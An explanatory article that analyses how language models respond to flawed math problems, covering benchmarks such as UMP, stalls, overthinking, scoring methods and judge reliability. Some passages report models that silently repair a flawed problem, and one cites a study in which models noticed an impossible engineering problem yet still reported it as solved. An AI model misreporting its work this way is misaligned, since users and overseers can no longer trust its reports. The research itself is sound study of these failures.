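# How math-specialised language models fail on flawed problems, and what narrow fine-tuning costs

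## What are math-specialised models and flawed problems?

A math-specialised model is a language model trained further, mainly on mathematical text and worked solutions, to solve more mathematics problems. A flawed problem has no proper answer as written, because a needed fact is missing, two conditions conflict or an assumption is false. A well-posed problem has a definite answer that follows from what it states. The usual mathematics tests for language models consist of problems with known answers, so a high score doesn't show how a model handles flawed ones.

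In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on a benchmark of 1,129 flawed problems, each paired with the sound problem it was made from. In one sound problem, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds of it on rent, donates a quarter of what remains and gives his daughter $700, which leaves him $800. In the flawed version, he donates three quarters of the remainder, so he has only $500 left and cannot give her $700. One model in the paper's illustration answered that Zaid has −$200 left. Another wrote more than 14,000 tokens of apology and rechecking. The team also reports that some math-specialised models stall, returning neither an answer nor an objection.

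### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its vocabulary holds somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them. At each step the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

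Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. The software running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

The temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is. Suppose three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At temperature 0.5, the first rises to about 87 percent and the last falls below 2 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100 percent and the procedure becomes greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token.

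Greedy decoding should give the same response on repeated runs. However, *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) documents models repeating the same text endlessly at low temperatures. Ma and colleagues used greedy decoding for the general-purpose and math-specialised models they ran themselves, a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models, and the default setting for models they reached through a company's interface. The differences they found between classes of model may therefore come partly from the decoding settings.

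A model stops writing when it produces a special stop token or when the text reaches a maximum length set by the operator (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026). Some operators add other rules. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a detector that halts generation once a phrase has recurred too often. The length limit matters for flawed problems because a model that is still repeating the same reasoning when it reaches the limit gives no answer, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether another thousand tokens would have produced one.

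During its basic training, a language model learns to give high probability to the text in its training corpus, but it has no mechanism for checking a statement against the world. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) concludes that high probability means text is typical, not that it is correct. A fluent solution to an impossible problem can be very typical text, so a model can give it high probability.

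### How developers make a math-specialised model

Qwen2.5-Math, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a well-documented family of math-specialised models. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of training on top of the company's general Qwen2.5 models.

The first is further pretraining, which continues next-token training on new data. The team assembled more than a trillion tokens of mathematical material: web pages, books, code, encyclopedia entries, exam questions, and many problems and solutions that an earlier Qwen mathematics model had generated.

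The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses, in this case step-by-step solutions. The team gathered 580,000 problems in English and 500,000 in Chinese and had its current best model attempt each one several times. When a problem had a known answer, the team kept attempts that reached it. Many problems were synthetic and had no definitive answer, so the team took a weighted majority vote among the attempts and treated the winner as the likely correct answer. This produced 2.5 million worked solutions. A further set of examples taught the model to solve problems using a Python interpreter.

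The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For each problem the model wrote 32 responses. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response's reward with the average for its group, so a response gains probability by beating its siblings on the same problem. The reward was

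$$r = \sigma(0.5\,r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

where $r_v$ is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not, and $r_m$ is the opinion of a second network, the reward model, which the team had trained to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes that opinion into the range between 0 and 1. A response with the right final answer thus always scores above 0 and one without it always scores below 0, however elegant its reasoning. The reward model only orders responses within each group.

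To choose problems for this stage, Yang and colleagues had models attempt each candidate eight times and kept those the models solved two to five times. They reasoned that a model has little to learn from problems it nearly always or almost never solves. That left 66,000 problems, each with a reference answer.

Specialised training works for math. On MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems, the Qwen2.5-Math model with 7 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) scores 83.6 percent. Alibaba's earlier general-purpose model scores 69.0 percent with 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many. But on the math model's download page, Qwen, the team that built both, advises against using the math series for other tasks. Narrow training can make a model lose abilities it had before, which researchers call forgetting.

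### General-purpose, math-specialised and reasoning models

Ma and colleagues sort their 19 models into three classes. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, have been tuned to follow instructions on any subject. The math-specialised class includes Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math and a few others. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer.

The best-known open reasoning model of that period is DeepSeek-R1. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) began by applying RL to a general base model with no SFT beforehand. DeepSeek-AI rewarded the model for correct final answers and for placing its reasoning between designated markers, but did not tell it how to reason. During training, the model's responses grew much longer, words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, and its success rate on AIME, an American high-school mathematics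 competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The company trained DeepSeek-R1 itself with a longer pipeline that alternated SFT and RL and added non-mathematical material.

The classes overlap. Both Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-R1 were trained by RL with GRPO, using rewards that depended on whether the final answer was correct. One difference is sequence length. Alibaba fine-tuned its mathematical models on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, while DeepSeek let its model write 32,768 tokens or more during RL.

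Some models belong to two classes. DeepSeek also released smaller reasoning models made by distillation, which here means SFT of an existing small model on 800,000 examples. It made one of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ma and colleagues class R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as a reasoning model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as a math-specialised one, though both were trained from the same base and share its mathematical pretraining. If they behave differently on flawed problems, that pretraining alone cannot be the reason.

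### Five kinds of flaw

The benchmark sorts its flawed problems into five kinds. Most of the examples below follow an earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), but the pen problem is made up.

| Kind of flaw | What is wrong | Example | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined variables | A needed fact is missing | Pens cost $2 each. How much did Ana pay? | 12% |
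| Illogical scenarios | The situation is impossible | How many kittens did the hamster have? | 6% |
| Incorrect assumptions | A premise is mathematically invalid | Someone divides a cake into a negative number of pieces | 39% |
| Misused units | Units are wrong or do not fit together | A box measures 5 grams by 6 grams by 4 grams | 15% |
| Inconsistent conditions | The conditions contradict each other | A salesman buys 48 sneakers, sells 17, then sells "the remaining 35" | 29% |

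The shares above differ from the totals that Ma and colleagues report, in which inconsistent conditions are the most common flaw at 40.9 percent. Their totals give equal weight to four source collections that range from 19 to 682 problems. We instead weight each collection by its size, which makes incorrect assumptions the most common flaw.

The kinds of flaw also differ in how badly they break a problem. A request for the smallest multiple of 30 written only with the digit 2 has no answer, however charitably it is read, because every multiple of 30 ends in 0. In another item from the same work, a mother picks 15 apples, her daughter picks half as many, and the question is how many they picked together. This item is classed as flawed because people pick whole apples, but the arithmetic gives a single answer, 22.5, which a reader might reasonably accept. Similarly, a book 3,100 millimetres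 thick is absurd, but the arithmetic is sound. A model that calculates an answer to the apple or book problem fails by the benchmark's standard, but it makes a different mistake from a model that names a multiple of 30 made only of 2s.

### What can happen when a model meets one

The best response names the flaw. For the multiple of 30, it would point out that such a number must end in 0, so the problem has no solution. It may also suggest a correction or ask what the writer meant.

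A weaker response is for the model to decline to answer without giving a reason. A bare "cannot solve" avoids a wrong answer, but a student can't learn from it what is wrong with the problem, and it looks the same as giving up on a sound problem that was too hard.

Blind solving means answering a flawed problem as if it were well-posed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, did this with the multiple of 30. It wrote in its working that a number made only of 2s cannot end in 0, then answered 2222220. Sometimes the model silently repairs the problem instead. Given a triangle with a perimeter of "21 square inches", the same model wrote "21 inches" without mentioning the change. Silent repair may produce sensible mathematics, but it doesn't tell the person who wrote the problem that it was wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which tests models by asking them to prove false mathematical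 statements, gives no points for treating the statement as true, two for silently proving a corrected version, and three for stating openly that the original is false.

Overthinking is long reconsideration that makes no progress. When asked to compute 99² feet + 99 + 1, DeepSeek-R1 wrote early on that feet cannot be added to plain numbers, then discussed at length whether the unit was a typo, a distraction or a play on words. The term applies whether the model eventually names the flaw, solves the problem as if it were sound, or reaches the token limit.

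A stall is a response that ends, or is cut off, without an answer, an objection or a question. Ma and colleagues describe a model that does this as becoming "paralyzed". A stall may contain a loop, in which the model keeps repeating the same token or passage, but a model can also stall without repeating anything.

Newer models still fail in this way. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems, with one physically impossible problem in each pair. The prompts didn't warn that a problem might be flawed, but they required every reply to include a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. This rate is modest, but the test explicitly gave the models the option of refusing every time.

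### Why problems arrive flawed

Ma and colleagues worry most about tutoring. A pupil who miscopies an exercise and gets a confidently stated answer has no reason to recheck it. Teachers also increasingly use software to write exercises. *VeriMath* (2026), a system for producing test items, includes human review because generated mathematics can look plausible but rest on an invalid assumption.

Automated pipelines often have no such reviewer. Developers use language models to write training problems in bulk, and *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) warns that the questions, as well as the solutions, often contain errors. *Heimdall* (2025) trained a model to check solutions and ran it on 8,192 synthetic problem-and-solution pairs from NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems. The checker marked nearly half of them incorrect with high confidence. The share of flawed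 problems must be lower, because some of those pairs will have had a sound problem and a bad solution, but NuminaMath's curators had similar doubts about its synthetic part and planned to remove it. Qwen2.5-Math's fine-tuning data also drew on NuminaMath, although the technical report does not specify which parts.

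## What was seen when a math model was said to be paralysed?

Ma and colleagues claim that math-specialised models stall on flawed problems. They support this with one printed response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and a chart showing that this model repeats itself more when a problem is flawed. In the printed response, the model plans the solution correctly and gets the arithmetic right, but then writes the digit 6 over and over at the step where the flaw becomes apparent. They do not report how many responses end this way.

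### How the wording changed

In an appendix to the May 2025 version of their work, Ma and colleagues write that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct "often becomes paralyzed" by flawed problems, cannot identify what is wrong and cannot go on to a meaningful response. In the introduction they make a weaker claim, that math-specialised models "may fail to initiate reasoning". They say that general-purpose models typically answer confidently without noticing the flaw, and that reasoning models typically overthink. The claim of paralysis is missing from the 2024 version, whose results tables cover only general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

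The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 keeps the milder phrase in its introduction. It omits the appendices, so it contains neither the word "paralyzed" nor the response that word describes. In their summary of findings, Ma and colleagues use a different term, "semantic collapse", for both math-specialised and reasoning models, meaning that responses to flawed problems contain more repetition and less varied wording. The abstract mentions wrong answers and overthinking but not stalls.

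These phrases describe different behaviours. A model that failed to initiate reasoning would return nothing, or perhaps restate the problem and stop, whereas a paralysed model has started reasoning and cannot continue. A very repetitive response can still reach an answer. Only the printed response shows which of these the team saw.

### The votes problem

In one flawed problem, two candidates run for class representative, 80 students vote, and the winner gets 5/6 of the votes. The question is how many votes the loser got. It has no valid answer because 5/6 of 80 is 66⅔, and vote counts must be whole numbers. If the winner's share were 3/4, the result would be 60 votes to 20. The flaw fits the category "incorrect assumptions", which covers fractions of things that can't be divided.

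The model first sets out two steps: calculate the winner's votes, then subtract them from the total. In the first step, it calculates 5/6 of 80 as 400/6, reduces this to 200/3 and starts to write it as a decimal, 66.666...

The printed response ends in a long string of sixes. It does not include the subtraction, a figure for the loser or any mention that votes must be whole numbers.

The model did start reasoning, so "fail to initiate" does not describe this example. The phrase would fit if "reasoning" meant reasoning about whether the problem makes sense, which the model never begins. But it would then also fit the general-purpose models, which the introduction describes as blind solvers, and the introduction uses the phrase to distinguish math-specialised models from them.

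The flaw was mild, and the model stopped when it had everything it needed to finish. It could have subtracted 200/3 from 80 and answered that the loser got 40/3, or about 13.33, votes, which would have been ordinary blind solving. It could also have objected to the fraction. The grading instructions in the 2025 version allow full marks on incorrect assumptions for a model that rounds the numbers and explains why, so an answer of 67 votes to 13, with a note that 5/6 must be approximate, would probably have passed.

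Even if the model had got past the decimal, it might not have flagged 66.67 votes as nonsensical. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues showed models short phrases such as "there are 2.5 people" and asked whether they made sense. Several math-specialised models did noticeably worse at this than the general-purpose and reasoning models.

It is also unclear how the response ended. The model may have kept writing sixes until it reached its token limit, or the team may have cut the text to fit the page, as they did with some long responses from reasoning models. They wrote that the model was unable to proceed, which suggests that the sixes went on, but they do not give the length of the full response.

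### The flaw or the decimal?

The model starts writing a decimal that never ends at the same step that exposes the flaw, so either the decimal or the flaw could have caused the stall.

Every further 6 is a correct digit of 200/3, so there is no arithmetical reason to stop. By convention, people round, write three dots or leave the number as a fraction. A model that does none of these may carry on for reasons unrelated to votes. If so, it might also keep writing 6s on a sound problem, such as finding 5/6 of 80 litres, which is also 200/3.

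Four short problems could separate the two explanations:

| | Decimal never ends | Decimal ends |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed: votes must be whole | 5/6 of 80 votes = 66.666... | 17/32 of 80 votes = 42.5 |
| Sound: litres can be fractions | 5/6 of 80 litres = 66.666... | 17/32 of 80 litres = 42.5 |

If the model stalled on both problems in the left column and neither in the right, the decimal would be the cause. If it stalled on both vote problems and neither litre problem, the flaw would be the cause. If it stalled only on the first vote problem, the cause would be the decimal and the flaw together.

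Ma and colleagues do not report such a comparison, and their pairs of sound and flawed problems cannot replace one. A sound version of the votes problem must give a whole number of votes, so it differs from the flawed version in both respects.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct correctly answers 96.2 percent of the benchmark's sound grade-school problems. A stalled response has no final answer and counts as wrong, so the model stalls on at most 3.8 percent of them and clearly has no general difficulty finishing. But grade-school problems about votes or apples rarely involve endless decimals, so this result doesn't show how the model handles such decimals.

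Stalls on other kinds of flaw would be better evidence, because a question about a hamster's kittens or a box measured in grams need not lead to an endless decimal. If the model got stuck on those too, the decimal would be a poor explanation. According to the main text of the 2025 version, the appendix contains "detailed case studies" of the failure, but the appendix section on this model contains only the votes example.

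Greedy decoding, which the team used for this model, may also have contributed. It always picks the most probable token, so the model could not break out of a run of sixes while another 6 remained the most probable. The team had seen greedy decoding produce excessively long output in reasoning models, especially on flawed problems, so they ran only those models at a temperature of 0.6.

Ma and colleagues tested six temperatures between 0 and 1, but only on one reasoning model and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The general-purpose model behaved much the same at all six, which shows that greedy decoding (temperature 0) doesn't disrupt every model. The paper reports no such test for a math-specialised model, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct might have finished the votes problem at a temperature of 0.6.

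### Repetition without second thoughts

The chart gives the claim somewhat broader support, because it covers the whole benchmark. For each response, the team counted the ten-token sequences that occur more than once. Almost all models repeated themselves more on flawed problems than on sound ones, and reasoning models showed the largest increases. The team singles out only one math-specialised model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They describe its increase as "marked" in 2025 and "significant" in 2026, but they give no figure in the text and mention no statistical test, so "significant" is best read as "large".

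The team also counted phrases that signal second thoughts, such as "rethink", "wait" and "I misread". Reasoning models used these much more often when the problem was flawed, but math-specialised models did not. Both counts fit the votes example, where the model repeats itself without reconsidering.

A general-purpose model can also get stuck repeating the same reasoning. In one flawed problem from the 2025 version, a man buys birthday candles for two sons, one aged 12 and the other 15 years younger. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct works out that the second son is −3 years old, writes that this is impossible, and returns to the same age more than once before arriving at 24 candles anyway. It handles the problem badly, but its response shows the reader what the difficulty is, while the response to the votes problem does not.

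Neither count can identify stalls, though. Blind solvers don't write phrases of reconsideration either, so the absence of these phrases shows only that math-specialised models don't usually overthink. The repetition figure is an average, so a few extreme responses can raise it a lot. If each digit is one token, a run of 2,000 sixes contains nearly 2,000 copies of the same ten-token sequence. Suppose a model gives 100 responses with 20 repeated sequences in each. If one response becomes a loop with 2,000, the average doubles to about 40, although the other 99 haven't changed. A large rise in repetition could therefore come from many mildly repetitive responses or from a few that loop.

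### No number behind "often"

The appendix uses the word "often", but Ma and colleagues do not report a rate of stalls in either version. The rate can't be worked out from their main score, which doesn't separate stalls from wrong answers. Another language model grades each response A, B or C, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 points. A response that misses the flaw gets a C, whether it ends in a confident answer or a string of sixes.

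The score does set a loose upper limit on how often the model stalled. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averages 0.267 on flawed problems, so between 47 percent of its responses (if it received no As) and 73 percent (if it received no Bs) were graded C. Based on the score alone, stalls like the one on the votes problem could account for almost none of those Cs or nearly all of them.

This one model may also not be typical of math-specialised models. The team tested five of them, including a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model and others from different developers, but printed a stalled response from only one. The claim still seems to rest on this team's work alone. It would be easy to check, since anyone can download the model, run it on both versions of each problem at several temperatures, and count the responses that contain no answer, objection or question.

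## How can a failure on a flawed problem be measured?

A model may respond badly to a flawed problem because the problem is long or on a topic the model handles poorly, rather than because of the flaw. Researchers therefore often test models on pairs of problems. They edit a sound problem slightly so that it no longer has a proper answer, keeping the subject, the length and most of the words. If a model handles the original well and the edited version badly, the flaw is the likely reason. Ma and colleagues built the 1,129 pairs in their Unreasonable Math Problems (UMP) benchmark this way.

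### How Ma and colleagues built the pairs

The team took test questions from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, and two American competitions, AMC and AIME. They wrote rules for introducing each of the five kinds of flaw, and a language model applied the rules to produce a flawed version of each question and an explanation of the flaw. In the May 2025 version of the paper, *Large Language Models Are Struggle to Cope with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, that model is GPT-4o. In the 2026 version it is DeepSeek-R1, although both versions list the same number of problems from each source and the same mix of flaws.

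The team then checked automatically that each flawed question still resembled its original. A small network turned each question into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The team compared the two vectors using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction, and discarded edits that scored below about 0.8.

Three annotators, each with at least undergraduate training in mathematics, checked the remaining problems. They kept a problem only if the flaw was real and the wording was still close to the original. When a flaw was too obvious, as in a problem that mentioned "-3 people", the team rewrote the problem to hide the flaw better. UMP therefore tests subtle flaws, and a score on it doesn't estimate how often a model would catch the mistakes pupils make when copying out an exercise, some of which are glaring.

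Rahman, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers*, selected problems even more strictly for their FaultyMath benchmark. They had GPT-4 turn 2,000 sound problems into supposedly unsolvable ones and then try to solve the results. They kept the 635 that GPT-4 accepted as flawed only after reading an explanation of the supposed flaw. Human annotators found that 272 of these (43 percent) were solvable, which left 363. A benchmark of flawed problems that nobody has checked by hand is therefore likely to contain many sound ones.

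### The mix of flaws

A model's average score depends heavily on the mix of flaws in the benchmark. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) turned 100 grade-school problems into 389 unanswerable questions and tested four models on them. All four scored at least 92 percent on questions with missing information, but three scored below 10 percent on questions with an impossible premise.

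The totals that Ma and colleagues print for UMP give its four sources equal weight. Multiplying each source's percentages by its number of problems gives a truer picture of the mix:

| Kind of flaw | Problems | Share by count | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect assumptions | 436 | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Inconsistent conditions | 324 | 28.7% | 40.9% |
| Misused units | 168 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| Undefined variables | 132 | 11.7% | 8.1% |
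| Illogical scenarios | 69 | 6.1% | 4.0% |

Inconsistent conditions rank first in the printed totals only because the totals include the 19 AIME problems, 11 of which have that flaw. The models' average scores aren't skewed in this way, because the team weighted them by the number of problems.

### What a pair cannot rule out

An edit can change more than whether a problem is sound, as the endless decimal in the votes problem shows.

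Even an edit that preserves the mathematics can change whether a model solves a problem. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) renamed the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition. The typical model failed about 40 percent of the renamed problems whose originals it had solved. Its overall accuracy fell by only a few points, so it must also have solved many renamed problems whose originals it had failed. Much of the change in both directions is probably ordinary variation between attempts.

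A model that solves a problem but fails its flawed version might have failed after any edit, or on a second attempt at the original. It would help to test a third version of each problem, with an edit about as large as the flawed one that leaves the problem sound. The effect of the flaw would then be the number of failures on the flawed versions minus the number on the edited but sound ones.

### Scoring whether the model noticed

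Ma and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, grade each response to a flawed problem as A, B or C, worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points. A response gets an A if it identifies the main flaw, explains it coherently and proposes a valid correction, and a B if it notices the flaw only partly or explains it vaguely. The absolute score is the average number of points over all flawed problems.

The team describes this score as the proportion of flawed problems that the model explicitly identifies, but the half points make that inexact. A model could score 0.5 by fully explaining half the flaws or by vaguely noticing all of them. The A label also requires more than noticing a flaw, so a model that explains why 66⅔ votes are impossible but doesn't suggest a correction may lose half a point.

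Some flaws only appear partway through the working. To see that the votes don't come out whole, a model must calculate 5/6 of 80, and if it can't, it will miss the flaw. The relative score is meant to allow for this by using the same points but covering only flawed problems whose originals the model solves. If an original has several flawed versions, the score averages their points first, so that each original counts once.

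Suppose a model attempts five pairs:

| Pair | Solves the original? | Label on the flawed version | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | A | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | B | 0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | C | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | C | 0 |
| 5 | No | A | 1 |

The absolute score is 2.5/5 = 0.5. The relative score leaves out the fifth pair and comes to 1.5/4 = 0.375.

In the 2025 version, Ma and colleagues count an original problem as solved only if the model gets it right all three times. For models that use greedy decoding, this is hardly stricter than a single attempt, because all three responses should be the same. On flawed grade-school problems, 16 of 18 models scored higher when they could solve the original than when they could not, and on flawed MATH problems 17 of 18 did. This fits the idea that a model needs to be able to do the mathematics to find the flaw, but problems that are hard to solve may also have flaws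 that are hard to spot.

Relative scores are also hard to compare between models, because a weak model is scored only on the easy problems it can solve, while a strong one is scored on nearly all the problems. It would be fairer to compare two models using only the original problems that both solve.

Both scores treat a stall like a confident wrong answer. Golsefid's four-point scale comes closer to separating the two. It gives 1 for rejecting the question or naming what is wrong, 0.75 for expressing doubt, 0.25 for neither flagging the problem nor committing to an answer, and 0 for a confident answer. A stall would get 0.25, which seems reasonable because it is less likely to mislead anyone. But averaging hides the distinction again, since an average of 0.25 could come from a model that always stalls or from one that flags a quarter of the problems and confidently answers the rest.

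### Counting false alarms

A model that objected to every problem would catch every flaw and be useless. Tests of abstention therefore include sound problems too. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, define abstention broadly, as any response that refrains from directly answering the question. It may be a bare "I don't know", an expression of uncertainty or an explanation of what makes the question unanswerable. Two standard measures follow:

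$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{flawed problems on which the model abstains}}{\text{all flawed problems}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{flawed problems on which the model abstains}}{\text{all problems on which the model abstains}}$$

On a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound problems, a model that abstains on 60 of the flawed ones and 15 of the sound ones has a recall of 60 percent and a precision of 60/75, or 80 percent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. Here it is about 69 percent.

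Precision depends on how common flawed problems are, and most tests contain a far larger share of them than a user would send. If the same model received 1,000 problems, 50 of them flawed, and abstained at the same rates, it would abstain on 30 flawed problems and about 143 sound ones. Its precision would fall to 17 percent even though its behaviour hadn't changed. The share of sound problems on which it abstains, 15 percent in both cases, is more useful to report.

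*FinExam-10K* (2026) describes a detector for finance questions that lack the context needed to answer them. It caught 99.3 percent of these questions but also flagged 53.3 percent of those that experts considered answerable.

Accuracy on the original problems in UMP partly measures false alarms, because a model that objects to a sound problem gets it wrong, but it doesn't distinguish false alarms from arithmetic mistakes. *Dr. No* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, uses a stricter measure on paired problems, called dual accuracy. A model gets credit for a pair only if it solves the sound version and abstains on the flawed one, so a model that always answers or always abstains scores zero.

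Papers may use the same name for different measures. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark of science questions, abstention recall also falls when a model gives a wrong answer to an answerable question. A model can also abstain without understanding the flaw. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports separately how often a model abstains and how often it gives the right reason. Its instructions told models to write "I don't know" when a question had no answer, which warned them that some questions might not have one.

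### Measuring whether the model got stuck

Researchers have several ways to find trouble in the text of a response. None was designed to count stalls on flawed problems, and each also detects other things.

**Repeated sequences.** Ma and colleagues count repeated ten-token sequences, called 10-grams. Mathematical writing repeats itself for good reasons, such as carrying a long expression from one line to the next. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* reports that, under greedy decoding, 49 percent of the reasoning model QwQ-32B's responses to AIME problems counted as loops when the threshold was ten repeats of a 10-gram. Under a stricter rule, 4 percent did. When the researchers read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, nearly all were false alarms.

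The stricter rule calls a response a loop if some sequence of 30 tokens occurs at least 20 times. For models that write shorter responses, including math-specialised ones, the researchers lowered the requirement to ten. If each digit is one token, a run of 39 sixes meets this lower requirement because it contains ten overlapping copies of the same 30-token sequence.

Longer repeated passages are harder to catch. The smallest Qwen2.5-Math model could write only 3,000 tokens, so a passage of more than 300 tokens could not appear ten times. The rule also misses a model that keeps making the same point in different words.

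Two reasoning models from Microsoft's Phi-4 family often found the answer, presented it, and then kept repeating a sentence about producing the answer in plain text. These loops are not stalls, because the response contains an answer.

**Normalised token entropy.** This measures how varied the tokens in a response are. If token $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of a response that is $T$ tokens long, then

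$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H}{\log_2 T}$$

The normalised value is 1 if every token is different, because $H$ then equals $\log_2 T$, and 0 if the response repeats a single token.

A response of 1,000 tokens might contain 900 copies of one token and 100 other tokens that each occur once. The repeated token contributes 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.14 bits. The others contribute 100 × 0.001 × log₂(1,000), or about 1.00 bit. Dividing the total of 1.13 bits by log₂(1,000), which is 9.97, gives about 0.11, so the measure does detect an extreme loop.

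The normalised value also falls as responses get longer, although Ma and colleagues write that dividing by $\log_2 T$ makes responses of different lengths comparable. Ordinary text reuses common words, so $H$ tends to level off while $\log_2 T$ keeps growing. If $H$ stays at 7 bits, the normalised value is 0.78 for a response of 500 tokens and 0.66 for one of 1,500, a drop of 0.12 with no change in how the model writes. Ma and colleagues report average drops of 0.1 to 0.15 for reasoning models on flawed problems and treat them as a sign of collapse. Those models also tend to write more when a problem is flawed, so length alone could account for most of the drop.

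Comparing stretches of equal length, such as the last 500 tokens of each response, would remove this effect. But entropy would still ignore the order of the tokens, so shuffling a response would leave its entropy unchanged.

Ma and colleagues count reflective phrases in each response. Their list includes clear signs of second thoughts, such as "I misread", but also "let me", "correct", "instead" and "otherwise", which are all common in straightforward solutions. They don't divide the count by the length of the response, so longer responses tend to have higher counts.

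A good objection can also score as overthinking. The response "There is a mistake in the problem. Perhaps he sold 13 sneakers" contains two of the listed words, "mistake" and "perhaps", but no second-guessing.

One measure is the share of responses that reach the token limit. The software that runs a model usually records when this happens. Reaching the limit is the most direct sign that a model did not stop by itself, but the share depends on where the operator sets the limit.

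**Collapse and drift.** Hao and colleagues use response length to classify failures on edited problems that a model solves in their original wording. They call a failure collapse if the response has fewer than 200 characters or is less than 25 percent as long as the model's correct response to the original. They call every other failure drift. They interpret collapse as the model giving up and drift as the model continuing in the wrong direction.

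They report the two kinds of failure separately because a combined figure would hide how much the mix varies. When the new variable names were misleading mathematical terms, 63 percent of Claude Opus 4's failures were collapses, compared with 2 percent when the names were helpful descriptions.

The edited problems were all sound, so a very short response was nearly always a bad one. On flawed problems, the 200-character rule would misclassify some short and some long responses. "This is impossible, because nobody can cast two thirds of a vote" is an excellent response, but the rule would treat it as a failure because it has fewer than 200 characters. The votes response that ended in a string of sixes is the clearest stall on record, but it is much longer than 200 characters and would probably count as drift.

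This kind of collapse is different from the "semantic collapse" that Ma and colleagues describe. Golsefid uses the word in a third sense, defining a "Collapse Point" as the mildest level of disturbance at which a model's accuracy falls below 80 percent of normal. For unanswerable questions, the five levels are different kinds of flaw, not increasing severities of one flaw, so the Collapse Point only identifies the first kind on the list that the model handles badly.

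### How far to trust the labels

With thousands of responses to grade, most of these studies use a language model as the judge. Rahman and colleagues checked more openly than most whether the judge agrees with people. Two PhD-level reviewers read GPT-4-Turbo's responses to all 363 FaultyMath problems and decided that it had noticed the flaw in 63 of them. The team then tried five combinations of judge and prompt on the same responses. They rated GPT-4 with a simple prompt the best, with 88 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 80.

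Those figures sound better than they are. A judge that answered "no" every time would have been right about the 300 misses and scored 83 percent. The published numbers also allow the judge's decisions to be worked out:

| | Judge: noticed | Judge: missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: noticed | 46 | 17 |
| Reviewers: missed | 26 | 274 |

The judge failed to identify 17 of the 63 real detections and counted 26 others that the reviewers had rejected. Its F1 score for "noticed" alone is about 68 percent. The reported 80 percent averages that score with the much higher one for "missed", the easier label.

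The two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so the judge's detection rate of 19.8 percent was close to the reviewers' 17.4 percent. With other judges and prompts, the rate for the same responses was as low as 3.6 percent. A difference of a few points between two models could therefore easily come from the judge. The reviewers checked only one model's responses, so the errors might not cancel similarly for another model.

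Kirichenko and colleagues also found 88 percent agreement between their judge, a small Llama model, and human labels. The judges in both studies are old, and a current model would probably do better, but it would need its own check. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that relying on DeepSeek-V3 as a judge makes their scores somewhat unstable. They also tested DeepSeek-V3, so it graded its own responses.

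Model judges do much better when they can compare a solution with a known answer. Hao and colleagues had models from three companies grade the same 50 solutions to sound problems, and all three agreed on at least 49. It is harder to decide whether a vague remark about fractions counts as noticing a flaw.

Some flaws are debatable. In the apple-picking problem, the daughter picks 7.5 apples, and according to the benchmark's explanation, the fractional apple may be the "only unreasonable aspect". Annotators could record whether each flaw makes an answer impossible or merely odd, and researchers could report results for the two groups separately.

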